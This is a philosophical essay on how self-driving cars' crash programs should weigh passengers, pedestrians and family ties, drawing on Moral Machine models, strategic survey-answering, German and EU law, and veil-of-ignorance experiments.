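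The usual reply is that the constraint against killing still applies. If Ella may not do something to a bystander herself, she may not have a babysitter or a machine do it for her. This is a good argument against swerving into a cyclist who was in no danger to escape an oncoming lorry.

The reply's implications are less clear when the brakes fail and there are pedestrians ahead. In Philippa Foot's original trolley case, the driver makes the decision and will kill somebody whichever way they steer. A self-driving car is in much the same position, so a rule against killing can't simply forbid one of the two outcomes. If there are two pedestrians and one passenger, the rule seems to favour killing fewer people. If there is one of each, the defender can say that a family tie may decide between them.

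Even then, the pedestrian can object that the car brought the danger. People who ride in a fast, heavy machine benefit from it, so it seems unfair to make people outside it bear the harm when something goes wrong. This objection is reasonable against an adult who chose to ride, but weaker against a four-year-old in the back seat, who didn't choose to. The argument from delegation therefore seems to justify, at most, a tie-breaker when the passenger's claim is otherwise as good as the pedestrian's.

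Another reply is that a car on a public road has a public role, like a professor deciding which student to help. A private car is somewhere between the professor and John the neighbour, since one family uses it but everybody on the street depends on how it behaves. A robotaxi is closer to the professor, because its passengers don't own it and the company that runs it has no family. The company owes its passengers special care because they paid for a ride, as a bus driver does, but it owes that care equally to a mother of three and a man without relatives. Nor does a bus driver's duty to passengers entitle the driver to run over other people to protect them.

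Officials must also be impartial. A minister who wrote a crash rule to protect her own son would be corrupt. But an impartial official can still allow other people to be partial, as governments do when they let parents spend money on their own children. To let cars act on their passengers' family ties, the minister would have to show that this is fair to everyone, including pedestrians, and her own impartiality isn't enough to show that.

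A practical problem may be more serious than any of these. A program that protects passengers doesn't necessarily protect their families. If Ella is riding to work and her daughter runs into the road, a car that always saves its passengers will kill her daughter to save Ella. If Ella lends the car to a colleague, it will protect the colleague at the expense of a neighbour's child. To follow family ties, the car would have to recognise people outside it, perhaps from their faces or phones, and know how they were related to the owner. A parent with a clear idea of their duties might well find that a passenger-first program carries them out badly.

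### Letting owners choose

If the car is the user's proxy, the obvious solution is to let the user choose its ethical setting. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that ranges from favouring other people, through treating everyone equally, to favouring the passengers. The owner would choose the setting in advance and take much of the responsibility.

Takaguchi and colleagues support a choice of settings for a different reason, because more people might buy the cars. In their UK survey, 74% of respondents said they were likely to buy a self-driving car before they heard about crash programs. Only 47% were likely to buy one if every car had to save its occupants, but 77% would buy at least one of the three versions. Mandatory settings also put people off in Japan, where 82% were likely to buy a self-driving car at first, but only 60% were if all cars had to save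 pedestrians.

Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and replacing all its cars with self-driving ones would prevent 90% of them. If the benefit is proportional to the number of cars replaced, there will be about 577 deaths a year with 47% of cars replaced and 307 with 77%. If letting owners choose their cars' crash settings raised the share replaced from 47% to 77%, it would save about 250 lives a year, even if selfish settings caused 20 extra deaths in crash dilemmas. The "utility paradox" is that requiring cars to minimise deaths in a crash could cause more deaths overall, because people would keep driving their old cars.

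The paradox depends heavily on the survey, in which people said they would buy a car if every car had their favourite program. If owners could choose the settings, other people's cars would have different programs. Someone happy to own a car that saves its occupants may be less happy to walk near many such cars. People may also become more willing to buy once they see that the cars are safe, whatever their program. The argument applies only to the transition, and Takaguchi and colleagues themselves suggest that a government could let owners choose at first and introduce a common rule once most of the old cars have gone.

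Letting owners choose also has a drawback that doesn't depend on sales. Thoma cites an argument by Gogoll and Müller that everyone may choose a selfish setting even though everyone would prefer a world of more altruistic cars. A common rule that each person has reason to accept would then respect their different moral views about as well as letting them choose their own settings.

There are compromises between a free choice and a single rule. Takaguchi and colleagues mention a program that favours the occupants when similar numbers of people are at risk and otherwise saves the greater number. This is close to the tie-breaker that the argument from delegation might support. They also mention subsidies, and that insurers might charge more for selfish settings. But a higher premium would let rich parents buy protection that poor parents can't afford, and it wouldn't help the person on the crossing.

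Another compromise would let owners set their cars to sacrifice occupants more readily than the standard program does, but never less readily. This avoids imposing extra risk on strangers and seems acceptable for an adult riding alone. It is more troubling with a child in the car, because the owner would also be choosing to risk the child's life. A parent's duty to the child may be a better reason to limit this option than to allow settings that protect occupants more than the standard program does. The car could, for example, return to the standard program whenever it carries a child.

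### What the law allows

German law treats a parent who kills to save a child differently from a company that plans to do so. Paulo and colleagues explain that on the usual view, sacrificing an innocent person in an emergency is never justified but can be excused, which means it is still illegal but goes unpunished. Their example is a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can carry only one of them. He is excused because it would be too much to require him to drown. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code extends the excuse to people who act to save a relative or someone else close to them. A father who swerves into a cyclist to save his daughter may therefore escape punishment.

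An engineer can't rely on the father's excuse, because the engineer isn't related to the girl and isn't acting in an emergency. An owner who turns a knob in the driveway is somewhere between the father and the engineer. The owner is protecting their own child, but calmly and in advance, which makes it much harder to argue that obeying the law is too much to expect of them.

The rules for the programs themselves are stricter. The German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines rule out distinctions by age, sex, and physical or mental condition, though they say a general policy of reducing the number of injuries may be acceptable. They also forbid those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who aren't involved. Takaguchi and colleagues take this to mean that a car should not sacrifice pedestrians to save its occupants.

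Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. If a car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Being the owner's daughter is plausibly such a characteristic, so a car that recognised her on the crossing and hit someone else instead would probably break the law. The rule is less clear about a car that protects whoever is inside, which needs no information about them. Paulo and colleagues still describe the regulation of such dilemmas as ambiguous.

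A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles repeats the ban on weighing personal characteristics and adds that a vehicle may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than the lives of people inside. The selfish end of the ethical knob therefore seems to be illegal for vehicles under this regulation.

Other laws deal more with safety and responsibility than with whom a car should save. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but that standard doesn't settle what such a driver should do with a child in the back seat. In October 2026, the Italian government approved a draft Highway Code that defines automated and fully automated vehicles for the first time. According to Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, the draft creates a "controller"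 who must step in during emergencies and is responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. The article points out that making someone responsible for a crash doesn't determine who may choose the car's principles beforehand. A mother acting as controller could therefore be responsible for a program that she had no part in choosing and that put other people's safety before her own child's.

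## Are people's preferences independent of one another?

The voting system built from Moral Machine answers adds up the features of a crash one at a time, and estimates how much weight each voter gives those features from that voter's answers alone. This is much simpler than modelling how features and voters affect one another. But it goes wrong if crossing on a red light matters differently when the person crossing is a child, or if people's answers depend on what they expect others to do.

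### Features that change each other's meaning

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) represents a red light by the number of pedestrians crossing against it, so three jaywalkers give a value of 3 whatever their ages.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested an additive model on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The model gave each of the 20 character types a value, and penalised a group for crossing illegally and for being where the car would have to swerve to save it. It predicted 75.6% of the choices correctly. A neural network, which can learn how features combine, predicted 76.8% correctly. Neither could have done much better than 80%, because people who see the same dilemma often disagree.

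On average, the additive model predicts nearly as well as the network, but it gets some dilemmas badly wrong. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the same researchers describe a car that is heading for a boy crossing on red and can swerve into an old man crossing on green. An additive model predicted that 65% of respondents would save the old man, but only 35% did. When the choice was between a pregnant woman on red and a cat on green, the model predicted that 41% would save the woman, so a car following it would kill her to save the cat. In fact, 78% saved the woman. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing on red add up to more than the difference in value between the woman and the cat, but most people hardly care about the traffic signal when the alternative is a cat.

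The researchers looked for such mistakes by comparing the additive model with the neural network rather than with the raw answers, which contain some very odd results. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. After the researchers added features for the type of choice and for combinations of circumstances, their model was as accurate as the network.

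Agrawal and colleagues then ran an experiment on whether people excuse children for crossing on red. Some dilemmas pitted a child against an old adult, and others added a younger adult to each side. If the red light carries one fixed penalty per group, the two extra adults cancel out and people should choose as before. But participants saved the child's side less often when an adult was crossing on red with the child. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it, and absent in seven of the eight where they didn't. Participants still held the red light against a child crossing alone, but less strongly. The researchers compare this with criminal law, which often excuses children because they may not know they are doing wrong.

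A model that penalises each jaywalker separately could explain part of this, since two people crossing on red get twice the penalty of one. But under that model, an extra adult should matter just as much when the old person's side is on red, and it mostly didn't.

Adding a term for the combination solves the problem. Ana's function gives the car 1.2 points if the people it kills were crossing on red. She could subtract those points again when they are all children:

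$$u = -1 \times (\text{deaths}) + 1.2 \times (\text{on red}) - 1.2 \times (\text{on red}) \times (\text{all children})$$

If the car kills two toddlers who crossed on red, the score is −2 + 1.2 − 1.2 = −2. Swerving into the barrier scores −1, so the car swerves.

It is hard to know which terms to add. A simple description of the Moral Machine dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations, and the average respondent answered about 14 questions. Researchers can estimate a few important combinations by fitting one model to everybody's answers, as Agrawal and colleagues did, but they lose the separate models of individual voters. They also have to decide which combinations a car should use. When the crossing had no signal, participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a large person almost as if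 he or she had crossed on red. An accurate model would reproduce this prejudice as well as the sensible allowance for children.

Some ways of deciding don't fit any utility function. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as caring whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. That is easy to accommodate, because researchers can replace the number of dependents with a yes or no. Tie-breaking rules, which *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) includes in its simulated decision-makers, can be harder. Suppose Hugo chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, but treats a difference of one year as a tie and then picks the lighter drinker:

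| | Years gained | Drinks a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Patient B** | 11 | 2 |
| **Patient C** | 12 | 4 |

Hugo prefers A to B and B to C because A drinks less than B and B drinks less than C, but he prefers C to A because C gains two more years. No function can give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

None of this matters much when one group is clearly larger. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car towards groups of human figures. They mostly spared the larger group, and other features had limited influence. An additive score is probably adequate for such cases, and least reliable when the numbers are equal and the choice depends on age, law and responsibility.

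### When the choice depends on other people's cars

A buyer's safety depends on what everyone else drives. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller concluded from this in 2017 that the government should impose one crash setting on all cars, an argument Bracanović discusses in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars. If the cars protect their own occupants, 1.5 people die on average, compared with 1 if the cars minimise deaths. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and either car's setting is equally likely to determine who dies. If each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, minimising deaths reduces everyone's risk of death from a half to a third.

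But a buyer who controls only one car faces a different choice. With some illustrative figures for the buyer's own risk, in deaths per million people a year, it looks like this:

| | All other cars minimise casualties | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's car minimises casualties** | 3 | 12 |
| **Buyer's car protects its passengers** | 0 | 9 |

The protective car lowers the buyer's risk by 3 in a million, whatever other people drive. But if everyone buys one for this reason, everyone faces a risk of 9 in a million instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

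Someone who buys the protective car and votes to ban it is therefore consistent. They choose between rows of the table when they buy, and between 3 and 9 when they vote. This may explain some of the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy, though most respondents in 2015 opposed such a law.

A purely selfish buyer would choose the protective car whatever other people did. But Gogoll and Müller also expect people willing to ride in a car that minimises casualties to change their minds when they see others taking advantage of them. These people would accept a risk of 3 if everyone shared it, but not a risk of 12 so that their neighbours could be safer. A survey that doesn't mention other people's cars can't record this preference. In a representative German survey about ordinary traffic, Krügel found that participants were willing to take some risk to benefit other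 road users, which suggests that many buyers aren't purely selfish.

The argument also holds if buyers are motivated by duty to a child. Suppose the figures in the table are the risk to Ella's daughter. If Ella has a special obligation to keep her daughter safe, she ought to choose the protective car in either column, and so should every other parent. Each child's risk is then 9 instead of 3. Parfit makes this point about parents who each help their own child. This higher risk gives every parent a reason to support a common rule.

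A parent's duty may even strengthen the case for making the rule compulsory. An adult can accept a risk of 12 to set a good example. Ella could hardly justify imposing that risk on her daughter as an example to the neighbours, so appeals to be less selfish will not address her concern. If the law requires the common setting, she no longer has to make that choice, and she can accept the setting knowing that other parents have to accept it too.

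The argument is weaker if Ella's duty concerns what she does and not just how safe her daughter is. She may think a mother must never put her child in a car that might sacrifice the child, even if riding in it makes the child safer overall. But most parents already accept small risks from things that make their children safer, such as vaccines. As with Parfit's argument, parents whose children always travel by car may have no reason to support the common rule.

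Bracanović objects to a compulsory setting even if it saves lives. He argues that it uses the people it sacrifices merely as means, and that a majority vote can't make this right. He compares the setting to a survival lottery, in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save several patients. He prefers cars with no rule for choosing between lives.

Bracanović is right that a majority can vote for something wrong, but Gogoll and Müller don't rely on a majority. If the rule reduces every person's risk from 9 to 3, we can reasonably presume that each of them would consent to it beforehand, and Bracanović himself treats presumed consent as the difference between using people and using them *merely* as means. Also, a car without a rule for choosing between lives will still brake or steer in some direction, and its manufacturer can often predict who will be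 there.

### Answering a survey to get one's way

People who know that a survey will determine how cars behave have a reason to consider other people's answers before giving their own. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study what happens when a system averages people's weights, as the system built from Moral Machine answers does. Their model divides the public into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Every set of weights has the same overall size, so nobody gains influence just by choosing bigger numbers.

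Suppose 70% of people care only about saving more lives, with weights (1, 0), and 30% care only about saving pedestrians rather than passengers, with weights (0, 1). On a graph, the two sets of weights are arrows at 90 degrees to each other. If dilemmas are equally likely to vary in any direction, two sets of weights disagree in a share of cases proportional to the angle between them. At 90 degrees, the groups disagree half the time. The share of these disputes that the minority wins is

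$$\frac{\text{angle between the average weights and the majority's}}{\text{angle between the minority's weights and the majority's}}$$

If everyone answers truthfully, the average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). This is about 23 degrees from the majority's weights, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. The minority has less influence the more it disagrees with the majority. If the groups' weights were 150 degrees apart, they would disagree in 83% of cases, and the minority would win only about 13% of the disputes.

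Averaging still serves the minority better than a simple majority vote on each dilemma, where the minority would win none of the disputes because everyone in the majority votes the same way. Averaging is also close to proportional when the groups mostly agree. At 30 degrees, the minority wins almost 30% of the disputes.

The situation changes if people answer strategically. The majority can report weights of about (0.90, −0.43), pretending that they want to save passengers. The average becomes

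$$0.7 \times (0.90, -0.43) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) \approx (0.63, 0)$$

which points in exactly the direction the majority wanted. The false preference for passengers has cancelled the minority's honest preference for pedestrians. The minority can't improve its position by changing its own answer, because it is already pulling the average as far as it can.

Game theorists call a result an equilibrium when neither group can do better by changing its answer, and a pure-strategy equilibrium when each group also gives one definite answer instead of choosing at random. Feffer and colleagues prove that the minority wins no disputes in any pure-strategy equilibrium. With a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists as long as the groups' weights are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its answer. The researchers also argue informally that the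 members of a group don't need to conspire if they know how large each group is and the direction of the average.

Moral Machine visitors probably had little reason to answer strategically, because no car was going to act on their clicks. A binding survey would be different, since a cyclists' organisation or a taxi company could tell its members or drivers how to answer. Fioravanti and colleagues proved that many voting rules pick the same winner under certain conditions, but that doesn't protect the result against false answers.

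Feffer and colleagues consider several alternatives to averaging. One is to use the median of everyone's weights for each feature. This gives no individual a reason to lie, although a group acting together might still gain. But with only two groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Another option is random dictatorship, which means choosing one respondent at random and doing what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a respondent's answer matters only if it alone decides the result. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. But if a single draw determined how every car behaved for ten years, someone with monstrous views could make the decision. Drawing a new respondent for each crash would spread the risk, but then two identical crashes could end differently by chance, which the victims' families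 would not accept as a reason.

Feffer and colleagues also suggest that people discuss their disagreements as well as vote. A cyclist might persuade drivers to give more weight to pedestrians. No way of averaging their original answers could do that. But discussion works by letting people influence each other, so their views afterwards are no longer independent. A persuasive speaker with a bad argument could lead everyone into the same mistake, and the argument that a crowd's errors cancel out would no longer apply.

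Feffer and colleagues' model shows that averaging can be unfair, but it doesn't measure how unfair averaging would be in practice. Real people don't divide into two uniform groups, though Feffer and colleagues say that variation within groups wouldn't simply remove the problem. Real dilemmas also don't vary equally in every direction. Most people want to save more lives, so their weights may be much less than 90 degrees apart. People also can't report weights directly, and would have to work out which pictures to click to produce the weights they wanted. But in the voting system built from Moral Machine answers, a respondent could gain influence just by answering more consistently.

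### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called a preference external if it concerns what happens to other people, and argued that including such preferences in a utilitarian total counts some people twice. Suppose a car must kill either an executive or a homeless man, and each man's interest in staying alive is worth 10. A thousand onlookers each have a slight preference, worth 0.01, for saving the executive. Adding these preferences gives the executive 20 and the homeless man 10, so the executive counts double because strangers think more highly of him.

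H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nothing is counted twice, since each onlooker has one preference and it counts once. Leaving it out, he argued, would mean ignoring the onlooker. Hart is right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's objection doesn't require double counting, because a homeless man's chance of survival shouldn't depend on how much strangers admire him, even if each preference counts only once.

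The Moral Machine presents a more extreme case. All its respondents are onlookers, so removing external preferences would leave no data.

A defender of pooling can answer that the responses are judgments about what is right, not wishes that a car should satisfy. A jury's verdict also concerns someone else, and we don't consider it double counting. This is a good reply, but if the responses are judgments, strong feelings alone shouldn't give a respondent more influence, and we can reject a judgment that rests on prejudice, as we would reject a juror's.

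In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, arguing that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. Utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another. This would exclude a respondent's wish for homeless people to die, but much of the preference Moral Machine respondents showed for saving higher-status people could remain, since someone can admire executives more without wishing homeless people harm. Harsanyi later argued for excluding all external preferences, including kind ones.

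This is a problem for families, because Ella's wish for her daughter to live is also an external preference. A calculation that excludes it can still count the grief Ella would feel, since grief makes her own life worse. But suppose Ella will die in the crash whatever the car does, and the car can save either her daughter or Farid's son. Ella still has just as much reason to want her daughter to survive, even though she won't live to grieve.

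If we count loving preferences and exclude hostile ones, a child with more relatives gets more weight, as happens when a system averages relatives' votes. An orphan would then have the weakest claim to be saved. Love is also hard to separate from prejudice, since people who would save their own ethnic group first may feel nothing but affection for it.

Researchers would need to know why people gave their answers before excluding any of these preferences. Two Moral Machine respondents might click on the same picture to save the executive, one out of contempt for homeless people and the other because they assumed that the executive had children to support.

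## Does a veil of ignorance support the sum, the worst off or family ties?

People behind a veil of ignorance don't know who they will be, so they can't tailor their survey answers to their own interests. This removes at least one reason to distrust those answers. Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to add up everyone's utility, while Rawls expected them to protect the worst off. Psychologists have found some support for each prediction.

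### Experiments with equal odds

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first said what they would want for themselves if they were equally likely to be anyone in a dilemma, then judged the ordinary version. In one dilemma, pushing a person off a footbridge stops a trolley that would kill five others. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of living if the push happens and a one-in-six chance if it doesn't. Participants who considered the dilemma this way first were more likely to approve of pushing than those who went straight to the ordinary version.

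The exercise also made participants more likely to give a real $200 donation to an Indian charity, according to Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020). Participants first imagined being one of the people the money could help, with a one-in-three chance of being American and a two-in-three chance of being Indian.

In one study, 735 participants considered a self-driving car that could either kill nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Participants were asked to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". One group imagined having equal odds of being any of the ten people, so they had a one-in-ten chance of dying if the car swerved and a nine-in-ten chance if it didn't. A comparison group did similar sums with the odds reversed, giving them a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Everyone then judged whether it was acceptable to program cars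 to minimise deaths, and the group with equal odds approved more.

The researchers conclude that impartiality caused the difference between the groups, since both had to handle probabilities and imagine being other people. But reversing the odds also makes staying on course the selfish choice, so the comparison group had just practised giving the opposite answer. Some of the gap may come from people sticking to their earlier answers.

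A later pair of studies gives some reason to doubt that this explains everything. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would live 7.5 more years on average if the older one gets it and 27.5 if the younger one does.

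In the first study, with 414 participants, 66% of those who had done the veil exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. An exact repeat with 1,256 participants found 61% and 53%. The averages hide a large difference between age groups in the repeat:

| Participant's age | Acceptable to save the younger patient, no exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted this for themselves during the exercise |
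|---|---|---|---|
| **18–30** | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| **31–59** | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| **60 and over** | 33% | 62% | 62% |

The youngest group's approval didn't rise, though it should have risen towards 83% if people had simply repeated the answer they gave during the exercise. The people who changed their judgments were those who stood to lose from favouring the young, as we would expect if the veil removes self-serving bias. The figures for the oldest group are shaky, since only 37 of them did the exercise. When the researchers included people who had failed a comprehension check, the group's approval rose from 33% to 55%.

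The last two columns also show that many people don't judge what is right solely by what they would want behind the veil. Across all ages, 77% wanted the younger patient saved when they imagined they could be either patient, but only 61% then judged it acceptable. So at least 16% saw that saving the younger patient would be better for them behind the veil and still thought it would be wrong.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics. The dilemmas are a poor test of this claim, because a rule for protecting the worst off can give the same answers. In the car study, somebody dies whichever way the car goes, so the worst outcome is equally bad, and Leben's later algorithm would break the tie by saving the nine. In the ventilator dilemma, someone who dies at 25 is worse off than someone who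 dies at 65, so concern for the worst off could also favour the younger patient.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, made the two rules conflict in an online game. The 2,508 participants played in groups of four, each harvesting trees from their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

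Participants behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of a group would otherwise have chosen to help the worst off, these increases would raise the share to about 72% and 69%. The first, smaller study found an odds ratio of 9.3, but this estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

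After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil stuck to their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil made little difference among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, as 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others stuck to their choice.

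Weidinger and colleagues think people's choices behind the veil were motivated more by fairness than by a wish to insure themselves against a bad field. In their first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in these choices, whereas mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51.2%. The second figure is probably inflated, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and "it was fairer" is the obvious reason to give for having helped the disadvantaged. The veil also still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were bots, which is odd if fairness was the motive, because nobody can treat a bot unfairly.

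In the final study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the harvests. They no longer found a clear effect. With 235 participants, they could have missed one, but the word "disadvantaged" may have produced much of the earlier effect.

### Why the results differ

In the tree game, maximizing the total harvest means helping the players who already have the most, so anyone who dislikes inequality has a reason to reject it. That reason doesn't apply in the car study, where a bigger total means more survivors and the nine pedestrians weren't better off than the passenger to begin with.

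Unlike survival, which is all or nothing, trees also come in amounts, and a few extra may mean little to someone who already has plenty. The most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50, so choosing fairness cost them little.

The participants' tasks also differed. Those in the car study worked out their own chance of dying in one crash, while those in the tree game chose a principle based on a description of whom it would help, which draws attention to the recipients.

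An older experiment suggests that stating the odds doesn't by itself make people choose the highest average. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had people choose between principles for distributing income without knowing which of five income classes they would land in. Participants did know the probabilities (5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%). They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich and his co-authors found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with a high average. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts this experiment for groups of AI agents. This can help study which norms such agents settle on, but it can't tell us what people would choose.

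### Do equal odds build in Harsanyi's answer?

For certain deaths, they very nearly do. If a crash involves $n$ people and a program kills $d$ of them, someone with an equal chance of being anyone survives with probability

$$1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

This is highest when $d$ is lowest, so a cautious person and a reckless one should both pick the program that kills fewer people if they only care about surviving. With income, by contrast, a cautious person can accept a lower average in exchange for a higher minimum. So when Huang and colleagues gave people equal odds in the car study and told them to be selfish, only one answer made sense. The study really tested whether people would carry that answer over into a later moral judgment.

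Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, similarly object that swerving gave people better odds of surviving as well as saving more lives, so they may have chosen it out of self-interest. In their studies, they told people that they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian, with a 50% chance of each. They call this full perspective-taking accessibility, meaning that people can see the crash from every position in it. A selfish chooser then has a 50% chance of dying whichever program the car runs.

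Participants still favoured the car that minimises deaths and became more willing to buy it. The gap between the car they approved of and the car they would buy disappeared. Martin and colleagues conclude that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found this gap because their surveys asked respondents to take only the passenger's perspective.

This is good evidence that people don't need selfish odds to prefer fewer deaths. But a 50% chance of being the passenger isn't impartial between people. With ten pedestrians, the chance of being any particular one is 5%, so the passenger counts ten times as much as each pedestrian. The agreement between people's moral judgments and their buying choices may also not hold when they buy real cars, because buyers know that they will be inside the car they buy and that the cars that might hit them at a crossing belong to other people.

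Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, offered a third option. A car with one passenger is approaching three pedestrians, one of whom is standing slightly behind the others and isn't in its path. Participants saw these chances of survival, without the names of the rules. The last three columns follow from them:

| Rule | Passenger | Two pedestrians in the path (each) | Third pedestrian | Expected deaths | Your chance of living if you are equally likely to be each person | Your chance if you are the passenger half the time |
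|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protect the passenger** | 99% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 | 50% | 66% |
| **Minimise deaths** | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1.02 | 74.5% | 50% |
| **Protect the worst off** | 42% | 38% | 90% | 1.92 | 52% | 49% |

The instructions gave people "even odds" of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, which could mean either of the last two columns. A selfish chooser has no reason to protect the worst off on either reading. But of 239 Italian participants, 33% chose to protect the worst off when the table hid who was the passenger, and 42% did when it didn't. Most of the rest minimised deaths, and only 4% and 6% protected the passenger. In a follow-up with 76 people, who saw the two versions in varying order, protecting the worst off was the most popular choice in both (51% and 57%).

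So equal odds don't necessarily lead people to Harsanyi's answer, even when lives are at stake. Bruno and colleagues suggest that people saw the worst-off option as a more democratic way to share the risk. They describe its expected result as just below that of minimising deaths, but by their own figures it leads to nearly twice as many deaths and is barely better than protecting the passenger. Participants might have noticed this if the table had included a column for expected deaths.

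The researchers predicted that hiding everyone's role, which they associate with Rawls, would make people more likely to protect the worst off. It had the opposite effect in the main study and no clear effect in the follow-up. These studies don't test Leben's veil, because it also hides how many people are in each position, and participants could always count four people.

When a veil gives no odds, the answer depends on how people deal with not knowing them. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and a dislike of unknown risks. Philosophers also disagree about how people behind a veil would ration medical care. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, the survey about rationing care for newborns, mentions a case in which two patients compete for one life-saving treatment. Peter Singer and colleagues, who discuss this case, propose that a rational egoist behind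 the veil would assume an equal chance of being either patient.

Equal odds are still the natural choice for crashes, because any other odds would count one person for more than another. But this is a moral argument about how to design the veil, which researchers have to accept or reject before they run the experiment. If they accept it, a result in favour of fewer deaths can show that people find Harsanyi's reasoning convincing, but it can't independently confirm that he is right.

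### Impartial rules that let people be partial

None of these veil experiments gave participants a child to protect, so how the veil affects family ties has to be settled by argument. There are two very different views.

On one view, family ties are a bias that the veil removes. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* uses the veil as a model for withholding information that could distort a decision. A juror shouldn't know that the defendant is her cousin, and perhaps the person programming a car shouldn't know whose daughter is on the crossing.

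The other view starts from a distinction that the political philosopher Brian Barry drew in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). First-order impartiality means treating everyone alike in your daily conduct. Rules meet the standard of second-order impartiality if everyone could accept them on equal terms. Such rules can still allow people to favour some over others. For example, "parents may spend their evenings reading to their own children" favours no particular parent, and hardly anyone behind a veil would object to it. Barry preferred to ask which rules people could reasonably reject, but his distinction works just as well with a veil.

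Thomas Nagel reaches a similar conclusion in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). He thinks each of us can see the world from an impersonal standpoint, from which everyone matters equally, and from a personal one, from which our own lives and the people we love matter more. He thinks it would be too much to ask people to give up the personal standpoint altogether. He hopes that institutions can take on much of the task of treating people equally, leaving individuals freer to look after their own.

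This seems a better account of the veil than the first view. Choosers behind the veil don't know which child is Ella's, but they do know that parents love their children, and they would choose bad rules if they ignored that. That doesn't mean every rule in favour of one's own would pass. We wouldn't let a surgeon give the only donated kidney to her son, for example. And on Nagel's division of labour, a program that runs in millions of cars looks more like an institution than a parent.

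### Testing a rule that protects passengers

Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians, and 100 such crashes happen each year in a city of a million people who all ride and walk equally often. A rule that protects passengers leads to 300 deaths a year, while a rule that minimises deaths leads to 100. Protecting passengers therefore raises everyone's yearly risk of dying by 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000.

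Pedestrians have parents too, so appealing to grief may not help a defender of the protective rule. If each victim leaves behind the same number of people who loved them, the rule also triples the number of bereaved families.

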